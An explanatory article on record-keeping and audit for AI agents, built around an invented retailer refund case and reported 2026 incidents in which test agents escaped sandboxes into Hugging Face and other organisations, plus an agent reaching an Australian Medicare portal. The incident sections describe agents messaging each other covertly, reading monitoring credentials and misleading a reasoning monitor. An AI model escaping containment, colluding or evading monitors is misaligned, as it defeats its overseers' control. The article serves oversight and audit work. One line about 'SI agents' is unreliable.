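# Keeping records in step with AI agents that act across many systems

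## What an agent does in other systems and what record it leaves

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. A chatbot answers a question about a late parcel, while an agent may look up the order, book a new delivery, refund the postage and write to the customer to confirm the changes. Each action happens in another system, which may belong to a different department or company and may keep its own records or none.

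Record-keeping for agents lets people establish afterwards what an agent did across many systems and with whose permission. It borrows from computer logging, access control and financial audit. Most of the documents specifically about agents date from 2025 and 2026, and several are drafts still under revision.

### Agents, tool calls and credentials

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents broadly. A concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes them as systems that can make decisions and take action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". The NCCoE is still collecting comments on the project. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the same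 definition but now uses "SI agents", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI agents".

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, describes how an agent works as a loop. A person or another program gives the agent an instruction. The agent's software passes the language model that instruction, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output selects a tool, the software sends the request, and the tool returns a result, which the software can add to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model's output or the agent's own rules end it. So the order of steps can differ from one task to the next, and nobody can work it out afterwards by reading the program.

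Each request an agent sends to another system, such as a database query, a payment or an email, is a tool call. A call consists of the tool's name and the arguments that determine its effect, such as a customer number, an amount or a recipient. Under the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting models to tools, the model can find the available tools and call them on its own. The protocol's specification recommends but does not require that software on the agent's side log tool use for audit, so a product can conform to the protocol without keeping such a log.

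To get into another system, the agent presents a credential, such as a password, a key or a signed token that expires. The agent's authority is everything its credentials and permissions let it do, whether or not anyone intended it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a law firm's agent that summarises documents and emails them. Its task involves one outside lawyer, but its settings allow it to email any address, so its authority extends to every address. An investigator can learn from the settings what the agent could do, but needs records from the time it ran to learn what it did.

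Credentials vary in how much they reveal about the caller. An API key is a string that a program sends with its request, and any program that has the string can use it. Kasselman and colleagues warn that fixed keys of this sort "do not convey identity". Agents usually work for somebody, and a credential that identifies only the agent doesn't show whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks which credential an agent used and also "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". A delegation chain runs from the person who gave the task, through each agent, to the system that carried out the action. It can be long, because the tool that an agent calls may itself be another agent.

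An agent workflow is a task in which one or more agents act in several systems with little or no human action between the steps.

### Logs, traces and evidence

A log is a time-stamped list of events kept by one system. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) lists services and cloud environments among the places where such events occur, so most of the systems an agent calls could keep a log. People set up logs for different purposes, such as finding faults or billing customers, so two logs that record the same agent on the same morning may have little in common except timestamps.

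A trace joins the records of one task from all systems in order. To be joined, the entries need something in common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent calling another, with identifiers for the whole workflow, the present task and the task that called it. With all three, a reader can sort the entries into a tree and follow any action back to the request that began it. Getting systems with different owners to carry the same identifiers is hard and depends on identity standards.

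Evidence is a stricter notion than either, because it requires records complete and trustworthy enough to settle what was done, under whose authority and whether it was allowed. A trace can cover every step and still fall short of this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that has an entry for every database call but leaves out the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct any of the calls. It also describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log has only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or tried to get round it.

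Zhao gives an example of sufficient evidence, again with made-up records. The law firm's agent sends an email with an attachment and logs the permission it used. A separate server that issues permissions recorded that a named user approved that recipient and that exact file. Four seconds after the approval, the firm's mail gateway logged the delivery, with a matching fingerprint of the file. The finding is strong because three systems wrote the three entries and the agent controlled only one. Zhao points out that by default only the agent records each of its actions, so there is no independent record to check its log against.

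The evidence gap is the difference between the authority an agent has and the evidence kept of how it uses that authority. The gap widens when somebody gives the agent a new permission or switches off a log.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues begin with this case, in which the company needs to know what happened, whether its policy allowed it, and who or what was responsible.

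Accountability, auditability and auditing mean different things here. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for a violation. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for accountability to be possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence and judging it. If the system never recorded approvals, a company can commission a thorough audit and still be unable to hold anyone to account, because the auditor has no approval records to examine. More auditing will not help, because the company needed to set up the system to record approvals before the agent ran.

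Nian and colleagues allow three answers to whether an action was permitted. The action can comply with a rule, it can violate the rule, or the record can be insufficient to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry holds, nobody can decide the rule from the record, however many events it lists. For example, a company with millions of log entries and no field for approvals cannot check any rule that requires approval.

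*Auditable Agents* also claims that most deployed agent systems today cannot answer the three questions with confidence, but its support for this is weaker than its support for the distinction. The paper scans six open-source projects with its own tool, counts security weaknesses as a stand-in for poor records, and examines no commercial deployment. It acknowledges these limits. Zhao's paper is not an independent check, since Zhao also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*. The definitions do not depend on how common the problem is in companies, which remains uncertain.

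### One refund through five systems

In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent that handles 500 requests a day. Each request takes 24 tool calls: 8 to the customer records, 10 to the billing database, 4 to a document store, 1 to the payment system and 1 to the email system. That comes to 12,000 calls a day. The five systems' logs are also invented and do not represent any product's default settings.

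For any call, an investigator would want to know five things:

- the time of the call
- the actor, meaning the program or person that made it
- the arguments
- the result that came back
- the authority, meaning whose permission the call rested on

Trade-press advice for chief information security officers, such as TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, lists more items, including the model's version and its reasoning. The five items are enough to follow one refund, but some of the retailer's logs record more of them than others.

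| System | Calls per refund | Calls per day | Time | Actor | Arguments | Result | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 8 | 4,000 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Billing database | 10 | 5,000 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Document store | 4 | 2,000 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Payment system | 1 | 500 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Email system | 1 | 500 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

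A customer writes in on a Tuesday to say that a $48 lamp arrived broken. The agent starts with the customer records, where it finds the customer by email address, reads the order, the delivery date and any earlier complaints, and adds a note to the case. The log lists the time of each of the eight calls, the agent's name, the record it asked for and the permission it relied on, which the head of customer service had granted. The log doesn't include the data each call returned, so if a colleague corrects the delivery date on Wednesday, it won't show which date the agent read.

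The agent then queries the billing database ten times to find the invoice, confirm the charge, work out the tax and look for any earlier refund. The billing log records only the time and the agent's name for each query, so an investigator could tell that the agent used the database that morning but not which invoice it looked at.

The agent reads the refund policy, the warranty terms, the customer's photograph of the lamp and a reply template from the document store. The store does not log reads, so these four calls leave no record outside the agent. If the retailer rewrites its refund policy the following week, nobody will be able to show which version the agent applied.

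The payment is the most important step and has the fullest log. The log records the time, the name of the program that sent the request, the card, the $48 amount and the payment system's acceptance. But the agent signs in through an account that it shares with a nightly billing program and three members of the finance staff. The entry shows that the agent sent the money, but not whether it had the permission of the head of customer service or used rights that finance had set up for its own staff.

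Shared and borrowed logins can leave even less of a record than this. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own actions. In Zhao's law-firm case, the mail gateway's log shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's own log shows three. The extra email may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the gateway's log doesn't show which.

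The agent emails the customer last. The retailer's email system logs each use of the permission to send, so the entry includes the time, the agent's name and the permission from the head of customer service, but not the recipient or the wording.

Three weeks later, a finance manager notices that the customer had already received $48 for the same lamp two days before the agent paid. The retailer lets the agent refund an item if billing shows no earlier refund for it. The payment log shows when the agent sent the $48, which card it went to, and that the payment went through.

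Whether the agent was allowed to send the refund depends on what billing returned that Tuesday. The agent may never have looked for an earlier refund, it may have looked before billing posted the first payment, or the result may have included the earlier refund and the agent paid anyway. Different people would have to fix these faults, but the ten billing lines are the same in each case. The manager may not even be able to pick out the right ten, because an agent that handles several requests at once will leave their lines mixed together, and none of the five fields ties a line to a particular refund. In Nian and colleagues' terms, whether the refund was allowed is undecidable. Responsibility is also unclear, because the shared account breaks the delegation chain at the point where the money moved.

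### The same refund on a clerk's desk

A few years earlier, a clerk would have handled the lamp refund. If a refund took twelve minutes, one clerk could handle forty a day, and the retailer would have needed about a dozen clerks for the same 500 requests. At that pace, a supervisor could read a sample of the day's cases before going home and ask the clerk about an odd one while the clerk still remembered it.

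The clerk signed in with a personal login. The name in the billing log therefore showed both who had acted and whose permission the action rested on, because the clerk's job carried the permission and the retailer had a staff list showing who held which job. Finance would not pay without a form, so the clerk also filled one in, attached the printed invoice, ticked the box for "no earlier refund" and signed. Somebody else then made the payment. Zhao describes this as a common control, in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval is recorded separately. An agent, by contrast, often records its own approvals.

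The retailer's staff produced this evidence without intending to. They had personal logins because each of them needed an account, finance used the form to see what to pay, and the work was slow because people take time to read. The evidence was far from perfect, since clerks borrow one another's passwords and forms go missing, but it did not depend on the billing log, which recorded as little then as it does now. When the retailer gives the job to the agent, it drops the form, because the agent can read an invoice without printing it. Only the form had put the invoice, the check for an earlier refund and the approver's name together on paper.

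## Why agents get ahead of logging and review

The finance manager found the duplicate payment for the lamp three weeks after the agent made it. In that time the agent handled about 10,500 more requests under the same rules, and nobody knows how many of them it paid twice. A lag like this is made up of several delays with different causes, so a company that wants to shorten it has to know which delay took up the time.

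### Five intervals between an action and a changed rule

The delay between an action and its record is normally the shortest. A payment system writes its entry as it moves the money, and sending entries to a central store in nightly batches adds at most a day. But if nobody has switched on logging, as with reads in the retailer's document store, there is no record at all.

The time from record to notice ends when a responsible person sees that something looks wrong. Its length depends on who reads the entries, how often, whether anyone has set up an alert for the pattern, and how many entries there are. At ten seconds a line, one person would need 33 hours to read one day's 12,000 calls by the refund agent. In the lamp case, the payment entry existed from the Tuesday, but nobody compared it with the earlier refund until the manager did.

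Someone who notices something odd still has to find out what happened, whose permission it relied on and whether it broke a rule. This is quick when the records hold the answer and one team can read them all. It takes longer when the records belong to several companies, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Detection time, which runs from an action to the moment a responsible person learns that it was wrong, usually ends partway through this search.

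The time between understanding a problem and stopping the agent depends on who may switch it off, whether they can switch off that agent alone, and how much ordinary work stops with it. If the retailer suspends its agent, 500 customers a day have to wait. Someone with the authority to stop an agent can also eliminate this delay by stopping it on suspicion and investigating afterwards.

The time between stopping an agent and changing the rules ends when somebody corrects the permission, log or alert that let the action through. An administrator can change a setting in an afternoon, while a parliament may need a year to pass a law. A company that restarts the agent before the correction is made runs the same risk again.

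### The Hugging Face incident by date

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, ends with a table of events, most of them timed to the minute. The dates below come from that table and the report's text, and are in coordinated universal time. The "package service" is an internal system from which OpenAI's agents could fetch software.

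| Date (2026) | Event | Since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | Agents write a first unexpected file to the package service | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees some of the activity | 36 days |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 32 days |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident after the service fails | 8 days |
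| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online | 5 hours |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 47 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 3 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual internal activity | 3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5½ hours |
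| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own alert with the Hugging Face incident | 1 day |

At least about 76 days passed between the first unexpected write, which OpenAI describes as the first known one, in April, and the opening of a security incident. OpenAI reports no sighting by its staff in the first 36 days, but by the other 40, at least the internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages in the package service and going online without permission. A month after that sighting, responders traced the June alert to a particular security test and found the same message exchange, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

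The alert had not led staff to the intrusion, but an outage did. The agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and staff found signs of intrusion while restoring it. Outages are a poor way to detect intrusions because they depend on how busy the agents are and have little to do with whether the agents are doing something wrong.

OpenAI rebuilt the service within hours and closed the weaknesses its responders had found. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had outside access again about 47 hours after the rebuild. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know that agents had set up a channel to message each other, or how significant the messages were, although responders had seen the channel on 27 June. OpenAI therefore changed its rules and restarted the work with only a partial understanding of what had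 happened, while other people in the company knew more.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came two days later, just over eight days after the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Staff did not at first connect the alert to the intrusion. They did so on 20 July, when both companies' investigations found the same stolen credentials.

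OpenAI's table has eight more entries between the alert on 19 July and the first move to stop the test runs. In one, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July, as far as it knew, it had shut down its work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Parts of its plan of action were still in development when it published the plan on 26 August.

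### Records that existed and went unread

Two press accounts of the report emphasised different failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers who were running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stressed that staff had warnings and did not act on them. The dates support both accounts, but for different periods. In May and June, staff had the warning signs, and their decisions caused the delay. OpenAI reports no alert between 11 and 19 July, while agents were inside Hugging Face and for days afterwards.

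A lack of records was not the main trouble in either period. OpenAI could later say when events going back to April had happened, often to the minute, so its systems must have kept traces of them. Reading the records sooner might have shortened the 76 days, but more logging would have done little. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now runs over its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company was assessing itself and already knew what to look for, but it could make the estimate only because the reasoning was still on file.

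The retailer's billing log has the opposite problem, because the records themselves are missing. A company can search existing records late, but it can't create missing ones afterwards, so it has to start logging and accept that it will never settle the earlier cases.

The two failures are easy to confuse because in both the company finds out weeks late, but the remedy for one would not fix the other. Extra log fields would not have changed the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, and the retailer's billing log has no field that an alert could check.

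### How far a security test resembles ordinary work

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack systems, so the tasks required behaviour that a retailer would forbid. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and ran them without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its products have. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

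The tasks also pushed the agents towards other routes. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software of its public products could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own figures, but a reduction is plausible, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often a refund agent will misbehave.

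The delays carry over better to ordinary work, because their causes do not depend on the agent being under test. A tool raises an alert, a tired or busy person judges it harmless, and what one team knows does not reach another. In one respect, ordinary work is even harder to watch than a closed test, where any contact with the outside world is itself a warning. The refund agent has permission to send money, and a wrong refund looks exactly like a right one in the payment log.

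### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records for anything similar on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, 85 to 114 days before the search found it. On 27 July Anthropic told its testing partner and two of the organisations, but it could not reach the third at first. Neither of the two had noticed anything.

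The search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally used automated review on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss events this rare. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. The clerk's supervisor could rely on a sample because careless mistakes at a refund desk are common enough to turn up in one.

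Flagging more runs doesn't help unless people act on the flags. In the same post, Anthropic reports that staff who checked its training tasks dismissed some valid automated warnings as false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement about a live test when they let the June run continue.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its July search had covered only the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and it missed others that also had access. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The record of the January incident had therefore existed for at least six months before they found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for one of its own models to read, and that review found the same four incidents and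 no others of similar severity.

The September assessment also changed the explanation. In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real systems because they believed everything around them was part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model said it believed. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. It took about a day to find the first three incidents and more than a month to understand them, even with full transcripts.

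One of Anthropic's new monitoring methods reads a model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the incident that worries the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. An agent's explanation of its conduct can therefore mislead monitoring software as well as human reviewers.

The Medicare case began when OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, gives 18 June, probably because of the time difference.

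OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anybody in Australia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the incident, according to Antena 3.

OpenAI's email of 10 September went to an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they opened the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began to verify the claim the following Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

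The prime minister's office learned of the access 92 days after it happened. OpenAI found the incident in its own records after 54 days and told Services Australia 29 days later, and the news took another nine days to pass through the government. Better logs would not have shortened the last 38 days, because someone already had the essential facts and the delay was in passing them on.

OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. The strength of that assurance depends on whether the logs would have shown such access. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the government also believes the agent reached no personal data.

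| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 11 July | April onwards; a fourth incident in January | 19 June |
| Time until the company running the agent learned of it | 9 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest April incident; at least six months for January | 54 days |
| Further time until it told those affected | same day | 3 days for the July findings | 29 days |
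| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI has since become quicker, by its own account. Infobae reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

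Changing the public rules takes longer. In November the Australian government accepted the findings of an urgent review. *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* (Știrile ProTV, relaying the BBC) reports 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of AI incidents within set deadlines. Infobae notes that the government's announcement did not specify the deadlines or the penalties. In September, a minister had said he hoped parliament would pass new AI laws in early 2027, more than six months after the agent entered the portal.

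### Causes, tested against the cases

Speed is the cause people usually name first. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, counted about 70,000 messages among 1,200 agents. Their review covered one week, and at ten seconds a message, one reader would have needed almost five working weeks to read them all.

Speed mattered most just after OpenAI's rebuild, when the agents got out again in less time than the company needed to understand how they had got out before. It explains less in the other cases. Each of Anthropic's test runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person following a run would have had time to step in. The Medicare access happened early one morning, so any review would probably have come too late to prevent it, but the agent's speed did not affect whether OpenAI took one day or 29 to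 send an email.

Handoffs account for more of the delay. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company with agents in four business systems. The sales agent closes deals, the accounting agent books the revenue, the purchasing agent buys the outside services that a contract needs, and the personnel agent updates commissions. Every agent had proper permissions and every access review passed. After nine months, somebody comparing margins by hand found 87 cases in which the company had paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. Each system had recorded its own step correctly, and the loss was visible only by comparing all four. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, a consultancy that sells help with such problems, and their account is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof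 that it is common.

The documented cases all involve problems between organisations. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the record of one event, and until 20 July neither could see the other's part. Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet, and neither checked closely enough to find out. In the Medicare case, news passed from one organisation to the next and was delayed at each one. Handoffs also cause trouble within a single company, as they did between OpenAI's responders and its leaders in early July.

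These cases offer less evidence against shared accounts than their reputation suggests. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same login for the package service, and it stopped using that login for new work when it rebuilt the service. It does not say how much the shared login delayed its investigators. Anthropic does not list shared accounts among the causes of its incidents, and the agent at the Medicare portal used no account. The problem is probably bigger in ordinary business, because companies often connect an agent through an existing login, as the retailer did with its payment system.

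A fourth cause is that granting access takes less effort than setting up logging. A manager can grant a broad permission in a minute, but every system it opens up needs a separate decision about logging, often by a different owner. The retailer's head of customer service approved the agent once, and the agent then worked in five systems.

Anthropic's incidents are the clearest of the real cases. One wrong setting in the test environment gave the agents access to the whole internet instead of a few practice machines, while the company went on monitoring the tests as though they were closed off from it. Anthropic had spent months tightening its controls on internal agents and admits that this work did not cover its evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The Medicare agent shows that an agent with web access can also reach thousands of systems whose logs the company running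 it cannot configure. OpenAI is now building a common minimum standard of monitoring across its research systems, which suggests that coverage had been uneven.

A model upgrade can widen the gap even when nobody grants the agent new permissions. Suppose the retailer replaces the model inside its refund agent. The old model used the shared payment account only to send refunds, but the account also has rights that finance set up for its own staff, such as cancelling an invoice. A more capable model may find a use for those rights. The agent can then do more with the same permissions, while the logs still record as little as before.

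Evidence is mixed on whether agents get ahead of logging and review because they are more capable than expected. OpenAI attributes part of its incident to models that could do more than the designers of its controls had assumed, and its agents did find previously unknown weaknesses. But capability was not what made Anthropic's incidents possible. Its agents used basic methods and went through a connection that was open by mistake, and one of the models involved was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the four.

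A simulation in Anthropic's September assessment provides better evidence that the choice of model matters. Given the same scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts behaviour in real systems. The newer models behaved better in this case, but the size of the difference means that changing the model can alter an agent's conduct as much as changing its permissions would, even though the retailer's list of permissions would look the same before and after the upgrade.

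## Comparing what an agent may do with what its records can show

A company needs to list what an agent's credentials let it do, and what record each action would leave, before it can judge how wide its evidence gap is and where to start closing it. Any manager at the retailer could name the systems the refund agent uses on an ordinary day, but listing the actions its credentials allow in those systems takes longer, and listing the records those actions would leave takes longer still.

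### An inventory of agents and their reach

The inventory takes six steps:

1. Find the agents.
2. Name one person as the owner of each.
3. List every credential the agent holds.
4. List every system those credentials reach, directly or through another service.
5. List the kinds of action possible in each system, including those the agent's task never calls for.
6. Beside each kind of action, write down what record would remain if the agent took it.

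Finding the agents can be the hardest step. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, reports that 82% of organisations in one of its surveys had unknown AI agents in their systems. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments*, 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January 2026. The security company Token Security commissioned it.

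In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, whose company sells software for governing agents, describes how companies lose track of them. A developer builds one as a side project, changes jobs and leaves it running. A department connects one to an outside tool. Software suppliers build agents into products the company already rents, often switched on by default, and these never appear in the company's list of servers. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an AI leader who found that their company had no clear list of its active AI tools and models, because nobody had tracked what teams were building. A search for agents therefore has to cover accounts and keys, departments and software contracts, since no single one of these will reveal every agent.

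The owner should be someone who can withdraw the agent's permissions, and the role has to pass to somebody else when that person leaves. Companies often leave ownership vague. In Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a sponsor's summary of another Cloud Security Alliance report, 9% of respondents said their identity team manages agents' access. Elsewhere the job is mostly spread across security, engineering and IT. At the retailer, the head of customer service approved the refund agent, but finance set up its payment account. If the retailer makes her the owner, she will have to ask finance what that account can do.

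Credentials often allow more than anyone intended. In the report that Aembit sponsored, 74% of respondents said agents frequently get more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity, another security company, 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Some of those agents may have done only what their credentials allowed, even though their owners had not intended it.

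Reach through another service is easy to miss. Suppose the retailer's customer-records system passes any note marked "replace" to the warehouse, which ships a new item. The refund agent can add notes, so it can ship lamps, although nobody gave it access to the warehouse. The retailer's finished inventory, with the other permissions also invented, looks like this:

| System | What the credentials allow | What a refund needs | Record that would remain |
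|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Read any customer's file, add notes | One file, one note | Time, actor, arguments, authority |
| Warehouse, through notes | Ship a replacement item | Nothing | A shipment that names the customer-records system as actor |
| Billing database | Query any invoice | Queries about one invoice | Time, actor |
| Document store | Read every folder, including supplier contracts | Four documents | None |
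| Payment system | Refund any amount to any card, cancel invoices | One refund to the card that paid | Time, actor, arguments, result |
| Email system | Write to any address, attach any file | One message to the customer | Time, actor, authority |

The most reliable way to fill in the last column is to make one harmless call of each kind and check the log, because a product's manual may describe fields that nobody has switched on. The inventory should also mark any credential that can change or delete a log. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on the company's devices. When a user outside the privileged IT group asks it to clear the firewall logs as well, it does, because its permissions allow it.

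### Four measures of a record

Nian and colleagues define ten measures of how well a system's records would support an audit. Four of them quantify the last column of an inventory.

| Measure | Calculation | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Actions with any record ÷ all relevant actions | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Record fidelity | Required fields on record ÷ all required fields, averaged over the recorded actions | 59% |
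| Lifecycle coverage | Phases visible in the record ÷ phases that occurred | Cannot be computed |
| Attribution completeness | Actions with a full delegation chain on record ÷ all relevant actions | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |

Action coverage is a lenient measure because an action counts as covered if even one of its fields survives. For the refund agent, only the 4 reads from the document store have no surviving fields.

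Record fidelity depends on which fields the company requires. If it requires the five an investigator would want (time, actor, arguments, result and authority), the log entry for each of the 8 calls to the customer records has four of them, each of the 10 billing queries has two, the payment has four and the email has three. The average fidelity over the 20 recorded calls is therefore (8 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 20 = 0.59.

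An action counts toward attribution completeness only if its whole chain can be traced. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log has only the second agent's request, the immediate actor is known but the action scores zero, because nobody can trace it back to whoever began it. The retailer's chain is short, so a call counts as attributed if its log shows whose permission it rested on. The eight calls to the customer records and the one email all meet this test.

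Lifecycle coverage is the share of a task's stages, such as checking, waiting for approval, retrying and paying, that a reader can infer from the record. The reader must be able to tell both that a stage took place and which kind it was. None of the retailer's logs marks stages. A reader could guess that a payment entry belongs to the paying stage, but a refused first attempt or a wait for approval would leave no sign. Nian and colleagues concede that the measure cannot by itself separate a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that systems log the start and end of each stage. They also measure how much is missing, because a record that covers 90% of the stages may lack one step or a thousand.

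### How a good score can hide a bad one

The retailer logs 10,000 of its agent's 12,000 daily calls, so a manager can truthfully tell the board that it logs 83% of the agent's actions. But only 4,500 of the calls leave a record of whose authority the agent acted on. The payment call, the only one that moves money, is not among them. None of the 24 calls in a refund is recorded with all five fields.

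The scores can also rise without any improvement in the records. If the retailer switched off its billing log, fidelity would rise from 59% to 78% because the average would no longer include the least detailed entries. Coverage would fall to 42%, so the two scores need to be read together. If the retailer stopped counting reads from the document store as relevant, coverage would rise to 100% without any new log entries. The retailer therefore has to decide which actions are relevant before anyone calculates a score. It also needs a count of those actions from a source other than the logs being scored, such as the agent's own software, or it will miss calls that left no entry.

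Nian and colleagues set a separate threshold for each measure and require a system to meet all of them, so high coverage cannot make up for poor attribution. They do not say how high the thresholds should be, and acknowledge that this depends on the deployment's risks and rules.

Even with sensible thresholds, the scores give every call the same weight. Giving the agent its own payment login and recording the permission would raise attribution only from 37.5% to 41.7%. Recording the permission for the ten billing queries would raise it to 79%, but leave the payment as hard to attribute as before. The scores help a company find thin records, but it also needs to know what an agent could do where the records are thin.

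### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

An agent that can both read customer files and send email can send a customer's file to a stranger, even though neither permission does harm by itself. An inventory that rates each permission separately would not show this risk, so it has to rate combinations of permissions.

The retailer's table contains eight kinds of action, counting the warehouse shipment, which make 28 pairs. Most are harmless. Three could disclose information, because the agent can read customer files, invoices and documents and can write to any address. Another could compensate a customer twice, with a refund and a replacement lamp. With another, the agent could refund an invoice and then cancel it, so that the company's books show no sale. One person can go through 28 pairs in an afternoon. Fifty kinds of action make 1,225 pairs, and it is quicker to mark the actions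 that read sensitive data, send something outside, or move money or goods, and then look for agents with more than one mark.

Records also need to show what an agent's actions do in combination. The retailer's logs show that the agent opened a customer's file and sent a message a minute later, but not what data it retrieved or who received the message. The retailer could see that the agent had the opportunity to disclose the file, but could not show whether it did.

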